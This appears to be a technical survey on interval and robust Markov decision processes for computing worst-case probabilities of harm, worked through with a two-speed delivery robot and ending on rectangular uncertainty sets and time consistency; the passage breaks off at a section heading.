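# Interval and Robust Markov Decision Processes for Bounding the Probability of Harm

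## The probability of harm under a policy, and sets of possible dynamics

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a system that moves from state to state. At each step a decision rule picks an action, and the current state and the action together determine the probability of each possible next state. Engineers and computer scientists use MDPs to calculate, before a machine runs, how likely it is to reach a dangerous state. The calculation needs an exact probability for every transition, but these numbers often come from limited data or expert judgement. A robust MDP replaces the exact probabilities with a set of possible values. In an interval MDP, the most common kind, each transition probability has its own lower and upper bound. Engineers can then calculate how likely harm would be if the true probabilities were the worst that the set allows.

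### Harm probability in a single model

An MDP has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For each s and a, these probabilities sum to one. Textbook definitions usually add rewards, but to study harm we only need to mark some states as unsafe. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it may use the whole history so far and may randomise. A stationary policy depends only on the current state. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* that when all the probabilities are exact, a stationary policy without randomisation is enough to minimise or maximise the probability of reaching a given set of states.

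A stationary policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a process with no choices left, in which the current state alone fixes the odds of the next one. The harm probability of the policy is the probability that this chain ever enters an unsafe state, or, in the bounded version, enters one within a stated number of steps. Write V(s) for the unbounded harm probability from state s, and a for the action that the policy picks there. Then

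V(s) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′), summed over all next states s′,

with V = 1 in the unsafe states and V = 0 in every state from which no path leads to one. The equation averages over the first step: harm from s is as likely as harm from wherever the system lands next.

Without the zeros, the equation usually has several solutions, and V = 1 everywhere is always one of them, since an average of ones is one. The harm probability is the least nonnegative solution. If we start with V = 1 in the unsafe states and V = 0 everywhere else, and apply the equation repeatedly, then after n rounds V(s) is exactly the probability of harm within n steps. These values increase towards the least solution without exceeding it. Sangalli, Reubsaet and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Lower and Upper Hitting Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains*, show that with the zeros set, the solution for a Markov chain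 is unique, so ordinary linear algebra is enough to compute it.

### A robot with two speeds

Consider a delivery robot with four states. It is *moving* towards its destination, or *disturbed* because something has knocked it off its path, or it has ended its run in a *collision* (the unsafe state) or with the parcel *delivered*. While moving it can go fast or slow. When disturbed it has only one action, an attempt to recover. The engineers can bound the transition probabilities but cannot pin them down:

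| From | Action | To collision | To disturbed | To moving | To delivered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| moving | fast | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0 | 0.77 to 0.89 |
| moving | slow | 0.005 to 0.01 | 0.24 to 0.26 | 0 | 0.73 to 0.755 |
| disturbed | recover | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0 |

It is not obvious which speed is safer. A fast robot is more likely to collide directly, but slowing down makes a disturbance more likely, and a disturbed robot may collide while it recovers.

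The usual shortcut is to take the midpoint of every interval and treat it as the truth. Let x be the harm probability from moving and y the one from disturbed. Delivered contributes nothing, because no path leads from there to a collision. For the policy that always goes fast,

x = 0.02 + 0.15y and y = 0.10 + 0.90x.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x = 0.035 + 0.135x, so x = 0.035 / 0.865, or 4.05%. For the policy that always goes slow, the first equation becomes x = 0.0075 + 0.25y. The same substitution then gives x = 0.0325 + 0.225x, so x = 0.0325 / 0.775, or 4.19%. Under the point estimate, going fast therefore has the lower probability of harm.

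At the midpoints, fast is safer than slow by about 0.15 of a percentage point, which is a small margin to base a decision on. If the direct collision chance of fast is 2.13% instead of 2%, with everything else at its midpoint, slow is the safer policy. The engineers would have to record about 11,600 uses of fast to estimate a 2% chance with a standard error of 0.13 percentage points. The intervals in the table are far wider than 0.13 points, and the ranking reverses at their worst values, as calculated in the next section.

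The harm probability also depends on the horizon, so it means little without knowing which of the two versions it is. Again at the midpoints, the probability of harm within three steps is 3.77% for fast and 3.42% for slow. Within four steps it is 3.97% for fast and 3.98% for slow, and fast has the lower probability at every longer horizon. Slow defers some of its risk to the recovery phase, so a short horizon makes it look safer than it is.

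### Chance and ignorance

Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, use the example of a car to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. If someone pushes the car many times with the same force, its speed afterwards varies from run to run, for reasons too complicated to track. This is chance, or aleatoric uncertainty, and transition probabilities describe it well. The car's mass is the same in every run, but suppose that nobody knows it more precisely than between 950 and 1,050 kg. This is ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, and better measurements would reduce it.

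The robot example involves both kinds of uncertainty. Even with a perfect model, chance would determine whether today's trip ends in a collision. The probability is given as an interval from 0.01 to 0.03 because we don't know which model is right.

Averaging the possible models into one can give the wrong probability of harm, because it treats an unknown but fixed transition probability as if it were drawn again at each step. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-state example. A process stays in its starting state with probability X at each step and otherwise leaves for good, where X is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Suppose harm means still being in the starting state after ten steps. The average model has X = 1/2, so its harm probability is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. But if X is fixed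 for the whole run, the harm probability is X¹⁰, which averages 1/11 over the possible values of X. That is about 9%, more than ninety times the average model's figure.

So it is better to average the models' harm probabilities than to average the models themselves. This requires a probability for each candidate model, and Badings and colleagues point out that no choice of these probabilities is justified without information about how likely the values are. When such information exists, a Bayesian model can use it, whereas a set of models without probabilities discards it. Averaging can also be computationally hard. With one fixed but unknown model, finding the policy with the best average is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it and most experts expect none exists. Optimizing the worst case over a suitable set is tractable. Benyamine and colleagues prove a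 related result about dynamic programming, which solves such problems through one-step equations like the one for V. They consider criteria that depend only on the probability distribution of a policy's return and never rank a return lower when it is certain to be better. Among these, dynamic programming works only for the worst case, the best case and the plain average, and it works for the average only under further conditions, for instance if the model is redrawn at each step. It does not work for percentiles, such as the return that a policy achieves in 95% of the models.

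### Credal sets

A credal set is a set of probability distributions used in place of a single one. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set assigns to it, and the upper probability is the largest. The upper probability of a collision therefore equals one minus the lower probability of no collision. For a single use of fast, the credal set contains every triple of numbers that lies within the three intervals and sums to one. It includes the triple (0.03, 0.20, 0.77) but not the triple of upper bounds, which sums to 1.12.

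Philosophers have argued for decades over whether a set of probability distributions represents ignorance better than a single distribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses with one that has never been tossed. A single distribution gives heads a probability of one half in both cases, which hides the difference in evidence. With credal sets, the first coin gets one half and the second gets the whole range from 0 to 1. Isaac Levi, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, held that an exact number can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" even for someone who has thought the matter through.

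A second argument comes from how people bet. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but prefer "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single distribution fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. Ranking the bets by lower probability fits both, since the lower probability is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow".

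Defenders of single probabilities reply that the weight of the evidence shows up in how probabilities respond to new data, since an estimate based on a hundred tosses changes less after the next toss than one based on fewer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this but objects that it does not explain why anyone should prefer to bet on the familiar coin. Others attribute the urn preferences to a habit from real life, where a person who offers a bet may have rigged it. Sets of probabilities also have exact boundaries, and the robot's intervals include 0.03 but exclude 0.031 without any justification.

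However, much of this dispute does not need to be settled to bound harm. The practical reason to use a set is that the conclusion then depends only on the bounds, not on assumptions about which values within them are likelier. But the resulting bound on harm can be correct and still useless. In the two-state example, the set includes X = 1, so the upper probability of harm is 100%.

### What an upper harm probability asserts

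The uncertainty set of a robust MDP is a credal set over whole transition functions. The upper harm probability of a policy is the largest probability of harm it has under any transition function in the set. If the true dynamics lie in the set, the policy's probability of harm is at most this value. The bound is also tight, meaning that no smaller number would hold for every transition function in the set.

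The upper harm probability is therefore a bound that holds only if the set contains the true process. It doesn't estimate how likely harm is or show whether that condition holds. Sangalli and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the set as an "error margin" that, "we hope", contains the true process. Suppose a wet floor raises the direct collision chance of fast to 0.10. The harm probability from moving is then at least 10%, but the bound doesn't change because it was computed from values up to 0.03. A hazard missing from the list of states also leaves the bound unchanged. Widening the intervals makes the condition easier to believe, but it can only raise the bound or leave it unchanged.

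People often compare the result with a threshold. *PrIC3* (2020), which verifies MDPs with exact probabilities, calls a model safe if the probability of reaching a bad state is at most some λ, whatever the actions. Given an uncertainty set, a fixed policy passes under every model in the set if its upper harm probability is at most λ, and fails under every model if its lower harm probability exceeds λ. Otherwise the set is too wide to decide whether the policy passes, and a verdict requires more knowledge of the system.

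The same ideas go by several names. Work on imprecise Markov chains, which have sets of transition probabilities but no actions, uses the term "upper hitting probabilities". *Solving Decision Theory Problems with Probabilistic Answer Set Programming* (2024) mentions "transition credal sets" in MDPs. *Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* (2019) shows that the upper hitting probability is again the least nonnegative solution of an equation, here one that uses the worst distribution at each state. The result assumes that this distribution can be chosen separately for each state, which is close to the assumption called rectangularity in the robust MDP literature.

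### Who maximises what

Most of the robust MDP literature uses the opposite sign convention. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe a game between an agent who maximises reward and an adversary, "nature", who picks the transition probabilities to minimise it. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines the worst case as the lowest return over the set. Here the policy minimises harm and nature maximises it, so a "lower" or "pessimistic" value in those works corresponds to an upper harm probability. Giving a reward of −1 on entry to an unsafe state, and ending the run there, converts one convention into the other.

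This translation can fail in two ways. First, many results concern discounted rewards, which are multiplied by a factor below one for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a collision ten steps away counts for only about a third of an immediate one, so the discounted total is no longer a probability of harm. Discounting also guarantees that the one-step equation has a unique solution, so there is no need to single out the least one. Second, results about reaching a goal may not carry over to avoiding harm. For the robot, the lowest probability of delivery is one minus the upper harm probability, because every run ends, with probability one, in either a delivery or a collision. In a system that can run forever without reaching its goal or coming to harm, the guaranteed probability of success may be much lower than the guaranteed probability of avoiding harm.

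## 1973 to 2000: intervals on transition probabilities and the first algorithms

In *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*, a technical report at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Silver (1963) studied MDPs whose transition probabilities are not known exactly. Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, published algorithms for two versions of the problem, both with discounted rewards.

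The first version is the game between a policy and nature. When the objective is to minimise harm, the solution to the max-min form is the policy with the lowest upper harm probability. The max-max form uses the most favourable transition probabilities in the set, so its solution is the policy with the lowest best-case harm probability. Satia and Lave solved both with variants of policy iteration, which evaluates the current policy in every state, switches to a better action wherever one exists, and repeats until nothing changes.

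In the second version, which is Bayesian, each candidate model has a probability, and the aim is to find the policy with the best average over the models. An average always lies between the worst and best cases, so Satia and Lave used the two solutions of the game as lower and upper bounds in their search for a good Bayesian policy.

White and Eldeib (1994), in *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, described the modeller's knowledge of each distribution with a finite list of linear inequalities. They intended these to come from statistical confidence limits or from ordinary statements of likelihood, such as "a disturbance is at least seven times as likely as a collision". Their algorithms for the max-min problem include successive approximation, which updates the values one step at a time. With arbitrary inequalities, each update requires solving a linear program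 for every state and action. When each inequality limits only a single probability, the constraints are intervals, and a much simpler procedure solves these programs.

### The interval MDP

Givan, Leach and Dean (2000), in *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, gave the interval model its own theory. An interval MDP has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. For each state s, action a and next state s′, it has a lower bound l(s, a, s′) and an upper bound u(s, a, s′), with 0 ≤ l ≤ u ≤ 1. For every s and a, the bounds must also satisfy

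Σ l(s, a, s′) ≤ 1 ≤ Σ u(s, a, s′), summed over all next states s′.

This condition ensures that at least one valid distribution fits inside the bounds. If each probability rises steadily from its lower bound to its upper bound, their sum must equal one at some point. For the robot's fast action, the lower bounds sum to 0.88 and the upper bounds to 1.12, so the condition holds.

The set Δ(s, a) contains every probability distribution p that satisfies l(s, a, s′) ≤ p(s′) ≤ u(s, a, s′) for every s′. The uncertainty set of the interval MDP consists of all transition functions that take their distribution for each s and a from Δ(s, a). The distribution chosen for one state-action pair does not restrict the choice for any other.

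Some definitions add a condition on zeros. Suilen and colleagues allow a lower bound of zero only where the upper bound is also zero. Otherwise nature could remove a transition by setting its probability to zero, and the graph of possible moves would depend on nature's choice. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, call models that meet this condition, including the robot's, stable. They show that for complex requirements, such as returning to a charging station repeatedly, methods for ordinary MDPs also work on stable models but not on unstable ones.

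The definition was meant to simplify large models as well as to represent unknown probabilities. Dean, Givan and Leach (1997), in *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes*, grouped states whose transition probabilities to every other group differ by at most some ε, and recorded the smallest and largest value in each group as an interval. Suppose that "moving" covers a dry corridor, where a fast robot collides with probability 0.01, and a wet one, where it collides with probability 0.03. The interval from 0.01 to 0.03 then comes from grouping the two corridors, even if the engineers know both numbers exactly.

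The original model is generally not in the resulting set, because the robot's collision probability changes when it moves from one corridor to the other. Dean and colleagues prove that the bounds computed from the intervals still apply to the original model. Their prototype produced substantially smaller models, but only on toy problems, and they called these results "of questionable value".

### Value intervals

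A policy's value in an interval MDP can differ between the MDPs in the set, so Givan, Leach and Dean assign each state a closed interval that contains the policy's value under all of them. Their algorithm, interval policy evaluation, computes the narrowest such interval. When the value is the probability of harm, the ends of the interval are the lower and upper harm probabilities.

When each policy has an interval of values, it is less obvious which policy is best. Givan, Leach and Dean define a pessimistic criterion, which ranks policies by their worst case, and an optimistic one, which ranks them by their best case. The pessimistic criterion is the appropriate one for bounding harm. Both criteria use the other end of the interval to break ties, and *Reachability analysis of uncertain systems using bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (Wu and Koutsoukos, 2008) gives the formulas.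 *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes with Average Reward Criterion* (Tewari and Bartlett, 2007) later extended both criteria from discounted to average reward.

### The inner problem and its sorting algorithm

Suppose that we already have an estimate V(s′) of the harm probability from every next state. The inner problem for a state s and action a is to find the distribution p in Δ(s, a) that maximises Σ p(s′) · V(s′). The following procedure solves it:

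1. Sort the possible next states by V, from the most harmful to the least harmful.
2. Give each of them its lower bound. The spare probability is one minus the sum of these lower bounds.
3. Go down the list and raise each state to its upper bound for as long as the spare probability lasts.
4. When the spare probability no longer covers a full raise, give that state whatever is left. All later states keep their lower bounds.

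For the fast robot, the outcomes in decreasing order of V are collision (V = 1), disturbed and delivered (V = 0). Their lower bounds are 0.01, 0.10 and 0.77, which leaves 0.12 to distribute. Adding 0.02 to collision and 0.10 to disturbed uses all of it, so delivered stays at 0.77. The worst distribution over collision, disturbed and delivered is therefore (0.03, 0.20, 0.77). The same steps give (0.01, 0.26, 0.73) for slow. For recovery, they give a 0.15 probability of collision and a 0.85 probability of moving again.

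If the engineers had entered 0.70 instead of 0.77 as the lower bound for delivered, the spare probability would be 0.19. Collision and disturbed could still absorb only 0.12 of it, and the other 0.07 would go back to delivered. The resulting triple would be the same, so lowering the bound would not change the worst case.

An exchange argument shows why the greedy choice is optimal. If a distribution in Δ(s, a) has some state i below its upper bound and a less harmful state j above its lower bound, then moving a small probability ε from j to i respects all the bounds and raises the expected harm by the positive amount ε · (V(i) − V(j)). Such a distribution therefore cannot be the worst one. The greedy procedure leaves no such pair of states, and any other distribution without one can differ from it only among states with equal V, so its expected harm is the same.

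Sorting n next states takes on the order of n log n operations, and distributing the spare probability takes on the order of n. The sorted order depends only on V, so a program can sort all the states once and use the same order for every state and action. A general linear programming method is much slower, with a running time proportional to about n^3.5 times the number of bits of precision, according to *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026).

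Listing the extreme distributions, which are the corners of Δ(s, a), and trying each would be worse still. Bahmani and colleagues point out that Δ(s, a) can have exponentially many corners. If there are 21 next states, each with bounds 1/42 and 3/42, a corner has ten states at the upper bound, ten at the lower bound and one halfway between. There are 3,879,876 such corners, but the greedy procedure finds the worst one by sorting 21 numbers.

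The procedure also runs well on parallel hardware, although it looks sequential. Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2024), in *IntervalMDP.jl*, compute running totals of the gaps between lower and upper bounds along the sorted list. A graphics card can then use these totals to compute every state's share at the same time. Their program ran 200 rounds of updates in 30 seconds on their largest test model, which has tens of millions of transitions.

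### Robust value iteration on the robot

Robust value iteration solves the inner problem for each action and then picks the action with the lowest result. It starts with V₀ = 1 in the unsafe states and V₀ = 0 elsewhere. In every other state, each round computes

Vₙ₊₁(s) = minₐ max_p Σ p(s′) · Vₙ(s′), where p ranges over Δ(s, a).

After n rounds, Vₙ(s) is the lowest upper probability of harm within n steps that a policy can achieve from s, if its choices can depend on the number of steps left.

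In the robot's first round, only a direct collision counts. Fast has a worst case of 0.03 and slow of 0.01, so the value at moving becomes 0.01, and the value at disturbed becomes 0.15. In the second round, fast gives 0.03 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.06 and slow gives 0.01 + 0.26 × 0.15 = 0.049. The iteration continues as follows:

| Round | Fast | Slow | Value at moving | Value at disturbed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
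| 1 | 0.0300 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.1500 |
| 2 | 0.0600 | 0.0490 | 0.0490 | 0.1585 |
| 3 | 0.0617 | 0.0512 | 0.0512 | 0.1917 |
| 4 | 0.0683 | 0.0598 | 0.0598 | 0.1935 |
| limit | 0.0707 | 0.0629 | 0.0629 | 0.2035 |

Slow has the lower worst-case probability of harm in every round. The limit of 0.0707 in the fast column is the worst-case probability of harm from going fast once and slow afterwards. The value at the moving state rises unevenly because a detour through the disturbed state takes two steps. It grows by only 0.0022 between the second and third rounds, while still 0.0117 below its limit. A small change between rounds therefore does not reliably show that the iteration is nearly finished, and researchers working on model checkers later had to find safer stopping rules.

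Value iteration has to re-sort the states in each round because the order of their final values is unknown. Dean and colleagues observe that anyone who knew this order could select the worst MDP directly and solve it like any other. For the robot, the order never changes: collision, disturbed, moving, delivered. So nature's choices stay the same too, and two equations give the limit for each policy. As before, x is the harm probability from moving and y the one from disturbed. In the worst case, y = 0.15 + 0.85x for both policies, and

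- fast: x = 0.03 + 0.20y = 0.06 + 0.17x, so x = 0.06 / 0.83, or 7.23%
- slow: x = 0.01 + 0.26y = 0.049 + 0.221x, so x = 0.049 / 0.779, or 6.29%.

For the best case we reverse the sorting order, so that the spare probability goes to the least harmful states first. Then y = 0.05 + 0.95x, and

- fast: x = 0.01 + 0.10y = 0.015 + 0.095x, so x = 0.015 / 0.905, or 1.66%
- slow: x = 0.005 + 0.24y = 0.017 + 0.228x, so x = 0.017 / 0.772, or 2.20%.

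The value interval is therefore 1.66% to 7.23% for fast and 2.20% to 6.29% for slow. Fast is better in the best case and at the midpoints (4.05%, against 4.19% for slow). Slow is better in the worst case, so the pessimistic criterion reverses the choice based on the point estimate.

The reversal depends as much on what the engineers know as on speed. The intervals for fast are wider, so they allow transition probabilities further from the midpoints. If further tests halved their width around the same midpoints, the worst case of fast would fall to 6.02%, below the 6.29% of slow, and fast would be the better choice under the pessimistic criterion, even though the robot itself would be no safer than before.

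Policy iteration reaches the same answer in fewer rounds. If we start with fast, its worst-case values are 0.0723 at moving and 0.2114 at disturbed. With these values, a single slow step gives 0.01 + 0.26 × 0.2114 = 0.0650, which is lower than 0.0723, so the policy switches to slow. The worst-case values of slow are 0.0629 and 0.2035. A single fast step now gives 0.0707, which is higher than 0.0629, so no switch helps and the method stops.

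Researchers first proved guarantees for both methods with discounted rewards. Givan, Leach and Dean prove that for a fixed discount factor, their iterations converge in a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the problem. Asadi and colleagues prove a stronger result for policy iteration when the estimated probability of every next state has the same margin of error. For a fixed discount factor, the number of arithmetic operations is then polynomial and does not depend on how many digits the probabilities have.

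Harm probabilities have no discount factor, so neither result covers them. Wu and Koutsoukos show that without discounting, the updates still rise towards the least nonnegative solution if they start from zero. They prove this for a policy that maximises the probability of reaching the marked states, and state that the minimising case is similar. Their proof also covers the upper harm probability of a fixed policy, because there are no actions left to optimise. When the policy minimises and nature maximises, the iteration needs a further argument, which the robust dynamic programming papers of 2005 gave for their own criteria.

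### Other shapes of uncertainty

Intervals cannot express some knowledge about a distribution, such as that a disturbance is at least seven times as likely as a collision. This inequality rules out the triple (0.03, 0.20, 0.77), because 0.20 is less than seven times 0.03. If the engineers add it to the intervals for fast, the highest possible collision probability drops to 0.20 / 7, or about 0.0286, and the worst-case harm drops from 7.23% to 7.06%. The greedy procedure cannot handle a constraint that links two probabilities, so the inner problem becomes a general linear program again.

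Another common shape is the L1 ball, which contains every distribution whose absolute differences from an estimate, summed over all next states, total at most d. Total variation distance is half of this sum, so nature may shift at most d/2 of probability from some states to others. Suilen and colleagues describe a solution to the inner problem that again relies on sorting. To maximize the probability of harm, nature adds d/2 to the most harmful next state, or less if that would push its probability above one. It then removes the same amount from the other states, starting with the least harmful and emptying each before moving to the next.

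Whether an L1 ball gives a higher or lower bound than intervals depends on the problem. The smallest L1 balls around the robot's midpoints that contain all the distributions allowed by the intervals have d = 0.12 for fast, 0.025 for slow and 0.10 for recovery. For fast, the probability of a direct collision can rise by 0.06, half of d, from 0.02 to 0.08. The worst-case probability of harm becomes 11.75% for fast and 7.30% for slow. The L1 bound is higher than the interval bound here because the ball allows the whole error to fall on one rare and very harmful event, whereas the interval limits the probability of a direct collision to 0.03.

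With many next states, the comparison can reverse. Suppose there are ten, each with an estimated probability of 0.1. Intervals of 0.08 to 0.12 let nature move 0.02 of probability from each of the five safest states to the five most harmful ones, for a total of 0.10. An L1 ball with d = 0.04 also allows any single probability to be wrong by 0.02, but nature can move only 0.02 in total.

### Markov set-chains

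Meanwhile, probability theorists studied sets of transition probabilities, mostly for processes without actions. In the 1990s, Darald Hartfiel developed the theory of Markov set-chains, in which the transition matrix can be a different member of a given set at each step. Igor Kozine and Lev Utkin published a theory of Markov chains with interval probabilities in 2002. A typical problem in this field is to bound the probability of each state after n steps. The calculation can run forwards from the starting state, whereas value iteration runs backwards from the unsafe states. For a robot that always goes slow, both directions give 5.12% as the highest probability of a collision within three steps.

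## 2003: rectangular sets and bounds that stay consistent over time

Robust value iteration finds the worst distribution at each step separately. This gives the right answer in an interval MDP, because the choice of distribution at one step does not restrict the choices at other steps. But often the same unknown quantity affects several steps of a run. The worst-case probability of harm for the whole run can then be much lower than the step-by-step result, and a plan that looks best at the start can look bad halfway through, even if nothing unexpected has happened. In 2003, two economists worked out which sets of distributions avoid these problems.

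### A plan that changes at the checkpoint

Suppose a robot carries a load in two legs, and on each leg its grip holds with probability p. If the load falls on the first leg, the run ends without harm. Otherwise, the robot reaches a checkpoint. There it can continue over a busy walkway, where a falling load causes harm, or abort and lower the load on the spot, which causes harm with probability 0.3. The engineers know only that p is between 0.1 and 0.9 and is the same on both legs.

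| Choice at the checkpoint | Harm probability at the start | Highest value | Harm probability at the checkpoint | Highest value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| continue | p(1 − p) | 0.25, at p = 0.5 | 1 − p | 0.90, at p = 0.1 |
| abort | 0.3p | 0.27, at p = 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.30, at every p |

Engineers plan to continue because, when calculated at the start, continuing has a smaller upper bound on the probability of harm than aborting. If they repeat the calculation at the checkpoint, they drop the plan because aborting is then far better.

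The reason is that a weak grip offers some protection at the start, by making the load less likely to reach the walkway. With p = 0.1, a load that reaches the walkway will probably fall, but only one run in ten gets that far, so the overall harm probability is 0.09. Once the robot is at the checkpoint, a weak grip no longer offers this protection.

The successful first leg is evidence for a strong grip, since it is nine times as likely with p = 0.9 as with p = 0.1. But the engineers have no probabilities for the different values of p, so they can only apply Bayes' rule to each model separately, which is called prior-by-prior updating. Within each model p is fixed, so the probability of harm from continuing is still 1 − p, and across the models it still ranges from 0.1 to 0.9.

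### Epstein and Schneider's theorem

Time consistency, which economists usually call dynamic consistency, means that a plan judged best at the start is still judged best later. Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, asked when worst-case evaluation over a set of probability distributions, or priors, has this property. They describe the arrival of information as a tree, fixed in advance, with a branch for everything that the decision maker might observe next. Their axioms concern how someone ranks plans at each point of this tree:

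- *Conditional preference*: only what can still happen matters.
- *Multiple priors*: at each point, the ranking satisfies the axioms that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had used in 1989 to characterise worst-case expected utility.
- *Risk preference*: the ranking of lotteries with known odds does not depend on the date or on what has happened.
- *Dynamic consistency*: if two plans agree up to now, and one is at least as good as the other at every point that could come next, then it is at least as good now.
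- *Full support*: no branch of the tree has probability zero. This resembles the condition on zeros in some definitions of interval MDPs.

Epstein and Schneider prove that a person's rankings satisfy all five axioms exactly when the person judges each plan by its worst case over a closed, convex and rectangular set of priors and updates each prior in the set separately.

A set of priors is rectangular if it contains every distribution that we can make by pasting its members together. We take the probabilities of the first step from one prior. After each possible first observation, we may take the remaining probabilities from a different prior. If the first observation is either F or G, the set must contain

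m(F) · p(· | F) + m(G) · q(· | G)

for all priors m, p and q in the set. When m, p and q are the same prior, this is the ordinary law of total probability, so a set with one member is always rectangular. The engineers' set is not. Pasting the first leg of the model with p = 0.9 to the second leg of the model with p = 0.1 gives a grip that is strong before the checkpoint and weak after it, and no model in their set has such a grip.

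With a rectangular set, the worst case follows from a recursion. Let V(h) be the upper harm probability after a history h. Then

V(h) = max Σ m(x) · V(h, x), summed over all next observations x,

where m ranges over the one-step distributions that the set allows after h. V is 1 once harm has occurred and 0 after a safe ending. Epstein and Schneider's own version minimises utility and includes a discount factor. Over a finite horizon this factor may equal one, so the recursion covers the probability of harm within a fixed number of steps. For infinite horizons they add an axiom of impatience, which gives the distant future little weight, so that version concerns discounted values.

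The proof that consistency requires rectangularity uses this recursion. Under dynamic consistency, a plan's current value depends on the future only through its values at the next points of the tree. The worst case over the original set must therefore equal the worst case over the set of all pasted distributions. Since only one closed and convex set can represent a given ranking of plans, the two sets must be the same.

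### The rectangular hull and its price

Every set of priors has a rectangular hull, the smallest rectangular set that contains it. To construct it, we collect the one-step distributions that the original set allows after each history, then allow every combination of them. For the robot, this replaces p with two values, p₁ for the first leg and p₂ for the second, each of which can lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9.

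At the start, the harm probability of continuing is now p₁(1 − p₂), which can be as high as 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The upper harm probability of aborting is still 0.27. At the checkpoint, the upper values remain 0.90 for continuing and 0.30 for aborting. Aborting is therefore the best plan at both points, and the preference no longer reverses.

However, if the grip has a single p, the probability of harm from continuing is at most 0.25. The bound of 0.81 is valid but more than three times too high. Researchers have since found ways to reduce this excess for some kinds of sets.

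Whether 0.81 is too high depends on whether the two legs share one p. In a companion paper, *IID*, Epstein and Schneider (2003) distinguish identical experiments from indistinguishable ones. Repeated tosses of one coin are identical. Tosses of several coins that we know equally little about are only indistinguishable, because the coins may differ. If one robot carries the load on both legs, its grip may well be identical on each. If it hands the load to another robot at the checkpoint, the engineers may have the same interval for both grips but no reason to think the values are equal, in which case 0.81 is the correct worst case.

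Epstein and Schneider also describe how these two views lead to different bets. Suppose a coin's chance of heads lies between 1/3 and 2/3. One bet pays 1 for heads followed by tails, and another pays ½ if the two tosses differ in either order. If both tosses use the same coin, each bet has a worst-case value of 2/9. If the chance of heads can differ between the tosses and depend on the first result, the worst-case values are 1/9 and 1/6, so the second bet is better.

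The rectangular hull can include probabilities that are known to be wrong. Epstein and Schneider take the urn from the betting example, with 30 red balls among 90, and suppose that between 15 and 45 of the others are blue and the rest are green. Someone draws a ball, and we first learn whether it is green. In the hull, the probability of red ranges from 0.20 to 0.56, although it is known to be 1/3.

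Ceron and Vergopoulos (2020) give a more extreme example in *Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors*. An urn has as many red balls as yellow ones and as many blue balls as pink ones, so the probability of drawing blue or yellow is exactly one half. We first learn whether the ball is from the red and blue pair or the yellow and pink pair. The hull lets the proportions in one pair vary independently of those in the other, so the probability of blue or yellow can be anything from 0 to 1. If blue and yellow stood for harm, the upper bound on the probability of harm would rise from 50% to 100%.

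Epstein and Schneider defend the larger set by distinguishing the probability laws that a person considers possible from the priors that represent the person's choices. In their view, only these priors also reflect reasoning such as backward induction. Ceron and Vergopoulos support this with axioms. They start from a set of priors that represents the evidence, then require choices to respect that evidence and be cautious. The set that guides choices is then exactly the rectangular hull. This is a reason to use the hull to choose plans, but it does not make 0.81 the worst case among the models that the engineers think possible.

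### Rectangularity in Markov decision processes

For an MDP, the definition uses states and actions instead of a tree. Let U(s, a) be the set of distributions over next states that are possible for state s and action a. As Wang and Atia (2026), in *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, write it, an uncertainty set U is (s,a)-rectangular if

U = ∏ₛ ∏ₐ U(s, a).

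This is a Cartesian product, so U contains every transition function built by picking one distribution from each U(s, a). An s-rectangular set is a product over states only, U = ∏ₛ U(s), where each member of U(s) specifies the distributions for all actions in s together. Suppose a wet floor makes the delivery robot's fast and slow actions both more dangerous. An s-rectangular set can express this link, unlike an (s,a)-rectangular set. Neither kind can link the floor's effect in the moving state to its effect in the disturbed state.

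Interval MDPs are (s,a)-rectangular by definition, so the bounds of 7.23% for fast and 6.29% for slow are the exact worst cases for the intervals in the robot's table. If the engineers also knew that a single friction coefficient determines several of these probabilities, the true worst case could be lower, but intervals can't represent that dependence.

In the checkpoint example, the start and the checkpoint are different states, so the Cartesian product gives the same hull as pasting on the tree. When a run can return to a state, we must also decide whether nature must repeat its earlier choice there (static nature) or can make a new one (dynamic nature). Robust dynamic programming addressed this question in 2005.

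### Iterated upper expectations

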